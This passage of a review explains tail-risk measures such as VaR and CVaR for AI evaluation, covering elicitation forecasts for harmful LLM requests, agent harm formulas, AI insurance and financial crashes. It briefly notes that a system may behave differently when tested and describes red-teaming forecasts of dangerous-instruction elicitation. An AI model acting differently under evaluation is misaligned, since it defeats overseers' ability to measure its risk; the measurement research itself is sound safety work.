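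*Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. A developer supplies several candidate prompts, a set of typical queries, a way to score the answers, a risk measure, a maximum acceptable risk and a confidence level. The program runs the model with each prompt on every query, calculates an upper limit on each prompt's risk and returns the prompts, if any, whose limit is no higher than the maximum. The developer can then choose the one that gives the most helpful answers.

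In one test, the researchers compared 20 prompts for a chatbot on 3,500 queries. They required, with 95% confidence, that at least 92.5% of answers have a toxicity score of at most 0.05. The prompt with the most helpful answers failed this requirement on new queries, whereas the one selected by the method met it. But the requirement is a limit on VaR at α = 7.5%, so it doesn't restrict how toxic the other 7.5% of answers can be. The method can also limit CVaR.

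These guarantees apply to whatever score the developer supplies, and an automatic score may differ from human judgement. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a sample of human ratings. The method needs a set of prompts with several answers to each, a human rating and a machine score for every answer, a maximum acceptable CVaR and a confidence level. For each possible cut-off on the machine score, it keeps the answers that score below the cut-off and records the worst human rating among them for each prompt. It then estimates the CVaR of these ratings and adds a margin for sampling error. It selects the highest cut-off for which this total stays within the maximum, both there and at every lower cut-off. The deployed system generates answers until one scores below the selected cut-off, or declines to reply.

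The guarantee applies to the human ratings even when the machine scores are poor, but the system has to generate more answers before one passes when the scorer is poor. Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts with 40 answers each from Llama 2 7B. They set the cut-off with 60% of the prompts, and CVaR on the remaining prompts stayed within the target. The "human" ratings came from an existing toxicity classifier rather than from people, and the machine scores came from deliberately biased versions of that classifier.

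The paper's introduction mentions finite-sample guarantees, but the theorem behind the method holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit. Applying it to a finite set of prompts is therefore an approximation. This approximation was reasonable in the experiment, where α was never below 10% and the tail contained at least 600 prompts, but it would be much less reliable with only ten prompts in the tail.

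All three methods assume that the test cases are independent and come from the same distribution as the cases the system will encounter in use. But users may start asking different questions, attackers may adapt to the system, and the system may behave differently when tested. The guarantees don't cover these possibilities. Even when the assumptions hold, 95% confidence means that up to one test set in twenty can produce a limit that is too low.

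Zollo and colleagues relax the assumption for one kind of change, in which the mix of queries shifts but the risk of each query stays the same. The developer needs a sample of the new queries, but not their scores. A classifier estimates how much more common each type of query is in the new sample. The program then selects test cases to match and calculates a limit with an extra allowance for the classifier's errors. They tested this on 40,000 ordinary queries and about 39,000 that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The uncorrected limit on median toxicity was 0.00078, slightly below the actual figure of 0.00083, so it failed. The corrected limit of 0.01541 was valid but more than eighteen times the actual figure. A limit on CVaR would be harder to obtain because CVaR, unlike the median, depends on the tail.

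### Extrapolating beyond the worst test

Extreme value theory is a branch of statistics that estimates outcomes more extreme than any in the sample. In 1975 Pickands proved that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed a high threshold u follow approximately the same formula:

P(L − u > y, given that L > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ (xi) its shape. The tail is exponential when ξ is zero, heavier when ξ is positive, and has a maximum when ξ is negative. An analyst fits σ and ξ to the losses above the threshold, then uses the formula to calculate VaR or CVaR further into the tail. The result is very sensitive to ξ. The average excess over the threshold is σ/(1 − ξ), which equals 2σ when ξ is 0.5 and 10σ when ξ is 0.9, and becomes infinite when ξ reaches 1.

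In the lecture *Risk (Mis)Management and the Financial Crisis*, Shadwick (2010) applied extreme value theory to Citigroup shares. At the end of 2007, a normal distribution fitted to the previous 250 trading days gave an average loss of 5% on the worst 1% of days, while extreme value theory gave 9.7%. Only two or three of those 250 days fall in the worst 1%, so both estimates depend heavily on the assumed shape of the tail.

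Estimating that shape takes far more data than most AI evaluations provide. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measured the toxicity of a language model's answers before and after adding noise to its inputs. With 2,000 prompts, 100 answers lay above the threshold, and noise appeared to raise ξ from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was only 0.009. The data from the small test had passed a standard check of the formula's fit. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ between two models requires at least 31,400 prompts per model.

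The scale of the score caused a second error. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and many toxic answers score just below 1, which distorts the fit. On this scale, ξ was between about 0.9 and 1.2 for the four models tested, suggesting very heavy tails. After a transformation that removes the limits at 0 and 1, ξ was close to zero. A CVaR estimate based on the first figures would have been extremely large or infinite.

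Jones and colleagues avoid part of the problem by getting more information from each query. They measure its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows a particular harmful behaviour. A query's elicitation probability can be 0.1% even if the model refuses every time in a short test. Q(n) is the level that one query in n reaches or exceeds, which is the VaR of the elicitation probability at α = 1/n. To estimate Q(n) for larger values of n, they convert each probability p to −ln(−ln p), plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend a straight line through them.

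For example, −ln p might be 10 for the riskiest query in 100 and 8 for the riskiest in 1,000. Along a straight line, −ln p then falls by 20% for every tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast for the riskiest query in 100,000 is 10 × 0.8³ = 5.12. That is a probability of 0.6%, compared with 0.03% for the riskiest query in 1,000.

The main experiment used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with results from much larger sets. As a baseline, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the highest ten. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

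| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.31–4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer (from 1,000 queries) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, although 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% with 900 test queries and 90,000 in use. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. Forecasts that are too low give developers false confidence. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence or keyword. A smaller test sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct 75% of the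 time.

Jones and colleagues made forecasts for at most a thousand times as many queries as they tested, and they did not study changes in the kind of query. They suggest that extending the line to billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation. Extending it this far assumes that the tail stays straight well beyond the data and that no new kind of dangerous query appears there.

Schwarzer and Niekum found that this assumption can fail on real prompts. They analysed the probability that an answer to a toxic prompt would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast of the highest probability was too low for all eleven models. They divide the error into random noise, which tends to make forecasts too high, and the effects of the tail's shape. The forecast will be too low if the tail is heavier than the line implies, or if a rare and dangerous type of prompt is missing from the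 test. A method that uses only common prompts can correct the second problem only if those prompts contain information about the rare ones.

One solution is to fine-tune the model so its worst failures become easier to forecast. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the highest risk. On toxic prompts, a gentler version of the fine-tuning reduced the squared error by a median factor of 3.3.

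*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but under easier conditions. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, or 7,725 queries in total, and randomly assigned 30% to the test and 70% to simulated use. The simulated-use set was little more than twice the size of the test set, and a random split like this puts paraphrases of the same request in both.

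Evaluators can also search for rare failures with importance sampling, which Tamar and colleagues used to draw difficult Tetris games more often. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) found that importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in small models, and that both were better than ordinary sampling. But *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the search often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so the estimate is zero. The paper instead divides the event into stages. A probability of one in a million can be the product of six stages that each have a probability of one in ten, and each stage takes far fewer samples to estimate. Schwarzer and Niekum note that such methods deliberately cause many failures, which could be dangerous if the failures are severe.

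### Outliers and the scoring of forecasts

One extreme result can dominate an estimate of CVaR. Adding a loss of x to n tests raises the estimate by roughly (x − VaR)/(αn), which has no upper limit as x grows, whereas the VaR estimate moves at most to a neighbouring observation. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo criticised CVaR for this sensitivity in 2010 and argued that subadditivity conflicts with robustness to small changes in the data.

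This sensitivity is partly an advantage for someone worried about catastrophes, because a real extreme loss is important information. But a loss scored as extreme by mistake affects the estimate just as much. If an automatic scorer wrongly gives the highest possible loss to one answer in 1,000, that answer makes up a tenth of the tail at α = 1%. The estimator in *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) leaves out losses above a set level, which makes it more stable when tails are heavy but could also discard a real catastrophe.

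CVaR forecasts are also difficult to compare. Suppose an evaluator wants to know which of two teams better forecasts the same system's risk. If they forecast an average, the evaluator can score them by the squared difference between forecast and outcome, because the true average gives the lowest expected score. A similar rule works for VaR. At α = 5%, the penalty is 0.95 for each unit by which a loss exceeds the forecast and 0.05 for each unit by which it falls short. Statisticians call a quantity elicitable if some scoring rule always gives the correct forecast the lowest expected score. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns that using a rule that doesn't do this can lead to badly mistaken conclusions about which forecasts are better.

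CVaR is not elicitable, as Gneiting showed in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009; journal version 2011). This means that no scoring rule always gives the correct CVaR a lower expected score than any other forecast. For example, system A always loses 10, while system B loses 20 with a probability of 25% and otherwise loses nothing. At α = 50%, both have a CVaR of 10, so a valid rule would have to give a forecast of 10 the lowest expected score for each system. If a coin toss decides which system runs, each forecast's expected score is the average of its expected scores for A and B, so 10 would still have the lowest. But the combined system loses 20 with a probability of 12.5% and 10 with a probability of 50%, so its CVaR is (0.125 × 20 + 0.375 × 10)/0.5 = 12.5. No rule can therefore be valid in all three cases.

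Fissler and Ziegel (2015), in *Higher order elicitability and Osband's principle*, answered this objection by proving that a scoring rule exists for VaR and CVaR together, under mild conditions that risk managers can usually meet. The Rockafellar–Uryasev formula helps explain why, since CVaR is an ordinary average once VaR is known. However, each team must forecast both figures, and as *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management* (2017) notes, the evaluator can then compare only the pairs. A team with the better CVaR forecast could still score worse overall because of its VaR forecast.

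Joint scoring also needs enough outcomes to include the failures that matter. At α = 1%, a system that loses nothing except in the one-in-100,000 catastrophe described above has a true VaR of 0 and a true CVaR of 1,000. But in 99% of samples of 1,000 runs, every loss is zero, and any valid rule then gives a CVaR forecast of 0 a better score than the correct forecast of 1,000.

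## Financial risk figures in AI governance

The losses in the previous section came from single runs or answers, and most were scores. Companies, insurers and governments usually need a figure in money for a whole year. That figure depends on how often incidents happen and how much each one costs.

### From incidents to annual losses

Banks combine frequency and severity in the loss-distribution method, which they developed for operational losses such as fraud and system failures. If N is the number of incidents in a year and Zᵢ is the cost of incident i, the annual loss is

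X = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

In the simplest version, N follows a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that occur at a constant average rate, and the costs are independent draws from one distribution. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, start from this model in their analysis of catastrophic AI risk. An analyst usually works out the annual loss by simulation:

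1. Draw a number of incidents for one year.
2. Draw a cost for each incident and add the costs up.
3. Repeat this for many thousands of simulated years.
4. Sort the annual totals and read off VaR and CVaR.

Suppose a company's customer-service system causes an average of one incident every two years. Nine in ten incidents cost $100,000, and one in ten costs $2 million. The first row of the table gives the results at α = 0.05, and the other two rows each change one assumption.

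| Assumption | Average annual loss | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of incidents are large and cost $2 million | $145,000 | $300,000 | $2.05 million |
| 11% of incidents are large | $154,500 | $2 million | $2.11 million |
| Large incidents cost $20 million | $1.05 million | $300,000 | $20.05 million |

Raising the share of large incidents from 10% to 11% raises the chance of having one in a given year from 4.9% to 5.4%. This moves VaR from $300,000 to $2 million but barely changes CVaR. Making large incidents ten times as costly raises CVaR but not VaR, as with the bond in the first section. The company would need records of several thousand incidents to distinguish a 10% share from an 11% share, and at its current rate it would have about five in a decade.

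### AI value at risk

Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, applies the method to risks that include breaches of AI and data-protection law. The approach builds on FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), a cybersecurity model that divides frequency and severity into smaller estimates. In the main example, criminals alter a company's data so that its selection software favours men over women. The analyst gives three values for each input:

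| Input | Lowest | Most likely | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Attackers' capability | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Strength of the defences | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Lost productivity per attack | $1,000 | $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Chance of a fine or judgment | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Size of the fine or judgment | $4,000 | $8,000 | $14,000 |

An attack succeeds if the attackers' capability exceeds the strength of the defences, and with these values it nearly always does. About 5.2 successful attacks a year at about $10,800 each would cost about $56,000. Over 1,000 simulated years, the average annual loss was $55,884 and the 90th percentile was $87,879.

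Enríquez considers the simulated distribution unstable at both ends, so the method discards the lowest and highest tenths and takes the 95th percentile of the rest. The resulting "AI-VaR" of $81,589 is the 86th percentile of the full distribution (10 + 0.95 × 80 = 86), so about 14% of simulated years had a larger loss, not the 5% that a 95th percentile implies. Simulating more years would have made the extremes more stable without discarding the worst losses.

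The inputs are illustrative, and the fines are the hardest to estimate. Enríquez proposes predicting them from data-protection authorities' past decisions, because harm to people's rights is difficult to measure directly. A company can use such a figure to decide how much to spend on defences. It is less useful to a regulator, because undetected discrimination costs the company nothing and so adds nothing to its AI-VaR.

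### The risk of a single agent

An AI agent takes actions, such as moving money or editing records, instead of only producing text. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, adapt a formula from bank lending to these systems. The two researchers work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity. A bank's expected loss on a loan is the probability of default, times the share of the money it would lose on default, times the amount outstanding. For an agent, the formula becomes

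expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

The blast radius is the number of records, accounts or dollars the agent can reach. If each step independently has a probability h of a harmful action, the probability of at least one harmful action in T steps is 1 − (1 − h)^T. Severity is the size of the harm multiplied by the share the operator cannot recover. Recovery requires the operator to detect the harm in time and repair it.

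For example, an agent might take 100 steps per session with h = 0.01%, so the probability of a harmful action is about 1%. It can reach 500 accounts and cause a loss of $200 in each. If the operator detects 80% of cases in time and can repair 75% of those, 60% of the harm is recoverable. The expected harm is then 1% × ($200 × 0.4) × 500, or about $400 per session. Doubling the number of steps almost doubles this figure. (The paper describes the increase as more than proportional, but its own formula gives slightly less.)

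Multiplying three averages is reliable only if the factors vary independently, and an attack can worsen all of them at once. Suppose attacks occur in 3% of sessions. In those sessions, the agent has a 50% chance of taking a harmful action, which would reach 100 accounts. In ordinary sessions, the chance is 1% and the action would reach 10 accounts. The average chance is 2.47% and the average reach is 12.7 accounts, so multiplying them gives 0.31 accounts harmed per session. The true average is 1.6, about five times as many.

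Nagaraj and Lee found the same effect in a simulation in which attacks occurred in 3% of episodes. The true expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the averages, and attacks caused 98% of the worst 1% of episodes. They chose the parameters for illustration and say that estimating real values is an unsolved problem. They think the loss-distribution method suits agents better than the credit formula because harmful actions are rare and severe and their frequency is unstable.

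A bank also holds capital against losses well above the average. International rules for credit risk set the amount by the 99.9% level, which a bank should exceed in only one year in a thousand. Nagaraj and Lee argue that AI agents have no equivalent of capital:

- Capital and trading losses are both amounts of money, whereas an agent may leak data, lose funds and break a rule in one session, and these harms have no common unit.
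- A dollar of capital can cover a dollar of loss from any source, but a team that reviews an agent's actions cannot do the work of a system that reverses them.
- Later income can make up for a loss of money, but nothing can make leaked data secret again.

The paper therefore replaces the single risk figure with all the combinations of safeguards that would make a system acceptable. It also proves that, for irreversible harm, no amount of spending on detection and recovery can bring the tail risk within a set limit, so the operator has to make the harmful action impossible. The proof assumes that reviewers cannot intercept an irreversible action, which is reasonable for an agent working at full speed but not for a payment that waits for a person's approval.

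### Dividing a risk budget

A company that uses many AI agents also has to decide how much risk each may take. Banks face the same problem with traders. *Financial Risk Budgeting Methods*, an online reference from the Delegation Risk Framework, considers what people who delegate tasks to AI could learn from banks. A bank's board sets overall limits, committees divide these among lines of business, and managers pass smaller limits down to trading desks and individual traders.

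For this to work, the parts must add up to the whole. Suppose a company has a coding agent with a CVaR of $8 million and a support agent with a CVaR of $5 million, but their worst years do not coincide and the CVaR of the pair is $10 million. A standard way to divide the $10 million is to look only at the years in the combined tail and find each agent's average loss there, which might be $7 million for the coding agent and $3 million for the support agent. This is an application of Euler's theorem. If a risk measure R doubles whenever all the positions xᵢ double, then

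R = Σᵢ xᵢ × ∂R/∂xᵢ

Each term is one component's share of the risk, and the shares always add up to the total.

Positions in a portfolio can grow or shrink smoothly, but an agent either has a permission or does not. Some permissions are also dangerous only in combination. For example, an agent can leak customer records by email only if it can both read the records and send email. If an agent with both permissions has an expected loss of $1 million from such leaks, the risk of the combination is greater than the sum of the risks of each permission alone.

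The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the risk in this case. It averages the risk each component adds across every possible order of adding them, so each permission's share here is $500,000. But the exact calculation requires the risk of every combination. With 25 permissions, that means more than 33 million combinations, so in practice analysts have to estimate the shares from a sample.

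Delegation Risk Framework also lists reasons why budgets may work less well for AI than for trading. AI failures often come from a shared flaw rather than chance, past behaviour may not predict future behaviour, and interacting systems can create risks that no single system has alone. A budget also leaves out any type of failure that nobody has thought of.

### Strategies that share a model

Shared flaws matter in investment too, because many firms now build trading strategies on the same pretrained model. The capital asset pricing model (CAPM) is a standard theory of which risks investors get paid for. It gives the expected return on investment i as

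E[rᵢ] = r_f + βᵢ(E[r_m] − r_f)

where r_f is the return on a safe asset, r_m is the return on the whole market, and βᵢ measures how strongly the investment moves with the market. Investors can remove the rest of its risk by holding many investments, so according to the theory they receive no extra return for bearing it.

Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, extends the idea to strategies built on a foundation model, a large network that other developers adapt to their own tasks. The best strategy that anyone could build on the model takes the place of the market portfolio. The key quantity is this strategy's Sharpe ratio, which is its expected return above the safe rate divided by the standard deviation of its returns. The method estimates it in four steps:

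1. Build many strategies on one model by varying the trading rules, such as when to sell after a loss.
2. Repeat each strategy's historical test with random parts of the network switched off, and treat the variance between the results as the model's uncertainty.
3. Subtract this variance from the strategy's total variance.
4. Plot average return against the remaining standard deviation for all the strategies and fit a straight line. Its slope is the Sharpe ratio.

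Zhang tested five foundation models and five conventional ones on US shares and cryptocurrencies from January 2023 to January 2025, with a new forecast every second. The line explained 72–86% of the variation in average returns for the foundation models, compared with 17–47% for the conventional models. The foundation models did not clearly perform better. Their Sharpe ratios ranged from 2.41 to 3.87, and one conventional model reached 3.44, higher than four of the five. The estimated ratio fell steadily over the two years for one foundation model that Zhang readapted each week. Zhang attributes this decline to other traders exploiting the same signals.

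The tight fit suggests that a shared model makes strategies resemble one another, but it is weak evidence that they share a risk, because two strategies can have the same average return and standard deviation and still lose money on different days. The paper is also inconsistent about which risk investors get paid for. In the abstract, the shared risk is the model's own uncertainty, but the method subtracts that uncertainty and prices what remains.

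### Why insurers are excluding generative AI

Insurers have the opposite interest from these traders, since they lose money when many clients fail together. Consider an insurer with 100 clients, each with a 1% chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. Average annual claims are $10 million whether or not the failures are related. At α = 0.05, the insurer's CVaR is about $34 million if the failures are independent, but $200 million if all 100 clients use the same model and fail together.

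Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400–500 million from one company, according to the newsletter AI Central's *The coverage gap*. But he thinks they cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once.

Some insurers have responded by withdrawing cover. Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for most US commercial insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. One removes cover for bodily injury and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. The other removes cover only for advertising injury. AI Central reports that AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI claims, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion immediately.

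Many other policies do not mention AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which found that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI comes from such "silent" cover. Insurers have largely not charged for this risk, and some have not noticed it. The company sells AI insurance, so it benefits from such warnings, and some people in the industry consider them exaggerated. But RAND has no such interest, and its *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that some insurers exclude AI risks, some cover them specifically, and others do not mention them. It identified five ways in which AI losses could accumulate across types of insurance.

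Insurance specifically for AI is available, but only in small amounts. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. In the documents for its planned share offering, Anthropic warned that even the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

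Part of the problem is a lack of data on the loss-distribution method's two inputs, the frequency and severity of losses. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* proposes a federal database of AI incidents, modelled on aviation's system for reporting safety problems, to provide this data. It would help with common failures such as false statements by chatbots, but it would contain little about disasters that have never happened.

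### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The United States already asks insurers to estimate losses from unprecedented terrorist attacks. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes doing the same for AI. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress created a programme under which insurers must offer businesses terrorism cover and the government pays most of the losses above a threshold. If insured losses stay below a limit set by law, the Treasury recovers its payments through a surcharge on later premiums.

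Each year, the Treasury also describes an imaginary attack and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud provider with malicious software. The Treasury gives the exact location of the crash and tells insurers to assume that the cloud service returns within a week. Insurers estimate their claims for property damage, lost business and injuries, then work out how much they and the government would each pay. Participation has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and the programme costs $4 million to $7 million a year.

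An AI version would give governments cost estimates from people who calculate such costs for a living, which existing war games about AI do not provide. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe could be much larger than any of the terrorism scenarios and could set off further disasters. But they argue that the damage from an AI-assisted cyberattack or biological weapon would still resemble damage that insurers already know how to estimate. They add that many people considered terrorism uninsurable in 2001, and a market for terrorism insurance now exists.

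The Treasury's exercise estimates how much an attack would cost, but not how likely one is. A disaster that would cost $100 billion adds $1 billion to the average annual loss if its annual probability is 1%, but only $10 million if the probability is 0.01%.

The earlier *Dark Speculation* paper also includes probabilities. One team writes detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, and decision-makers combine the results. The process repeats as new scenarios appear. The paper recommends keeping the writers and underwriters independent of each other. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those nobody has imagined, those someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Someone who relies only on past losses in effect gives the first two groups a probability of zero.

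Other proposals would charge developers based on such estimates. Trout (2024) suggests a compulsory government insurance scheme in which developers of models above a certain size pay according to their risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose money if a specified disaster occurs. Each developer would pay a basic rate plus a surcharge that depends on an independent rating of its safety practices. Either scheme could reward safer developers before any disaster, but somebody would still have to estimate how much each safety practice reduces the risk.

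### When nobody knows the probability

Some critics think such estimates are impossible. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* classes AI threats as uncertainty because they are new and there is little evidence about them. Aaron Brown, a former chief risk officer of the hedge fund AQR, made a broader objection in his 2023 article *AI Risk*. He argued that rare and unexpected events dominate long-term outcomes, and that if people had enough data and theory to estimate these events reliably, they would no longer be unexpected.

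Carpenter and colleagues go further and argue that people cannot even list all the harms AI might cause, but they still favour making estimates. Underwriters who have to give a number for each step in a scenario may find that an alarming story depends on several unlikely events in a row, or that a disaster they had dismissed requires only one unlikely event. Other people can then challenge the numbers, which they cannot do when a government or company acts on an unstated guess.

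This argument supports writing estimates down more strongly than it supports relying on them. If expert estimates of the annual chance of a $100 billion disaster range from 0.01% to 1%, the CVaR at α = 0.01 ranges from $1 billion to $100 billion. A precaution that halves the chance for $1 million a year is worth buying even at the lowest estimate, where it reduces the average annual loss by $5 million. But an insurer could not set a premium from such a range, and a regulator could not use it to decide whether a developer meets a limit on CVaR.

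Pricing the most extreme harms would be pointless even if their probability were known. Hindustan Times observes that insurance against human extinction has no value because nobody would be left to pay the claim. The case for preventing extinction doesn't depend on insurance, and a dollar figure adds little to it.

### Capability thresholds and loss limits

AI developers mostly avoid the problem of unknown probabilities by measuring what a model can do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to estimate AI risk were largely limited to such capability tests. They argue that a capability score is an input to a risk estimate and cannot replace one. A test may show that a model can help someone write malicious software, but the resulting harm also depends on who uses the model, which targets they choose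 and how well those targets defend themselves.

Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as two linked tasks: setting out each step from a source of danger to the harm, and estimating how likely and how severe the outcome is, allowing for how one step affects the next. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. For AI, they suggest that developers model the risks, independent experts check this modelling, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They acknowledge that nobody can yet give firm guarantees for AI, because developers do not fully understand how their AI models work.

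The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The code does not require VaR or CVaR, and companies may express the result as a risk score or matrix instead of a probability distribution. To decide whether a risk is acceptable, a company normally defines risk levels in terms of a model's capabilities. Developers' own safety frameworks also rely mainly on capability thresholds, and no major developer is known to set a limit on annual tail losses.

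According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, a bill that Anthropic proposed to Congress in 2026 would let the government block a model that poses an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As reported, the proposal sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability, so a court would presumably have to infer one from the word "imminent".

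## How risk measures failed in financial crashes

Official inquiries have examined the worst failures of financial risk measures in detail. In 1998, 2007–08 and 2012, large firms lost many times more than they had expected based on their risk figures. The firms mostly used VaR or a similar measure, so these events are only indirect evidence about CVaR.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, winners of the 1997 Nobel prize in economics. It looked for pairs of similar investments with slightly different prices, bought the cheaper of the two, bet against the more expensive one and waited for the gap to close. Because the gaps were small, the fund borrowed heavily. At the start of 1998 it had about $4.7 billion of its own capital and about $125 billion of assets.

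Philippe Jorion, a finance professor who later studied the fund, estimated that it aimed for a standard deviation of about $45 million in its daily results. If those results had followed a normal distribution, the one-day VaR at α = 0.01 would have been about $105 million. In August 1998 Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so the gaps widened instead of closing. On 21 August the fund lost about $550 million, or twelve standard deviations, which is practically impossible under a normal distribution. It lost about $1.8 billion that month, and in September fourteen financial firms put in $3.6 billion to prevent a disorderly collapse.

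A committee of US regulators, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, concluded that LTCM and other firms had underestimated the chance that price gaps would widen in many markets at once. The fund's trades covered different countries and types of investment, and they looked largely unrelated in past data. But nearly all of them would lose money if investors became less willing to hold risky or hard-to-sell assets. Other firms had made many of the same trades, and when they sold too, prices moved further against the fund.

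### Five American banks in 2007–08

*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compared the daily VaRs of five large US banks with their trading results. O'Brien and Szerszen worked at the Federal Reserve, which had the banks' confidential data. Each VaR was a one-day figure at α = 0.01, so a bank's loss should have exceeded it on about 1% of days. The last two columns below show the bank's average VaR divided by the loss it actually exceeded on 1% of days, calculated from the paper's results. A ratio near 1 means the VaR was about right.

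| Bank | Days with losses above VaR, before June 2007 | Same, from June 2007 | VaR ÷ actual 1% loss, before | Same, from June 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0% | 2.7% | – | 0.5 |

The VaRs were too high in calm markets and too low in the crisis. Over the two periods together, four of the five banks had breach rates not significantly different from 1%. Their models would therefore have passed a backtest that only counted breaches, even though nearly all the breaches came during the crisis.

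*Causal Data Science for Financial Stress Testing* (Gao, Mishra and Ramazzotti, 2017) gives a more striking version of this result, in which the banks' average loss never exceeded VaR from December 2003 to April 2007 but did so six times from June 2007 to March 2008. A correct VaR would have had about two breaches in the second period. O'Brien and Szerszen do not state the count of six, which seems to come from their graph of the five banks' average results. Averaging can hide a large loss at one bank when the others do well, so the breach rates for individual banks are better evidence.

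Gao and colleagues add that a bank with capital equal to its VaR would have come close to bankruptcy six times. But this VaR was a one-day figure, and the rules at the time required capital for market risk of at least three times the average ten-day VaR, so the breaches show that the forecasts were poor, not that the banks nearly failed.

The same pattern had appeared before the crisis. An earlier study of six large US banks, which O'Brien and Szerszeń cite, found that VaRs from 1998 to 2000 were generally too high but that breaches clustered after Russia's default. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), the later version of their own study, reports that VaRs at the banks it covered were too high again after the crisis.

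### UBS and its safest investments

The Swiss bank UBS lost more than most of its competitors. It wrote down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008, according to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008). About half of this, $21.7 billion, came from a type of investment that almost everyone considered safe.

Banks had combined mortgages and other loans into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which paid investors in a fixed order. Holders of the "super senior" part were paid first and would lose money only after everyone below them had lost everything. This part had the top credit rating, AAA, and paid so little interest that it was hard to sell. UBS kept about $50 billion of it.

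UBS's April 2008 report to shareholders explains why so large a holding added little to VaR. UBS chose the price history for the calculation by credit rating, and prices of AAA investments had moved very little over the five years used. UBS had also bought insurance on many of these holdings and counted them as fully protected, with a VaR of zero. The insurance often covered only 2–4% of the holding, according to the press article *UBS gives a candid account of where it all went wrong*. If a $100 holding is insured against the first $2 of losses and falls by $40, the bank still loses $38.

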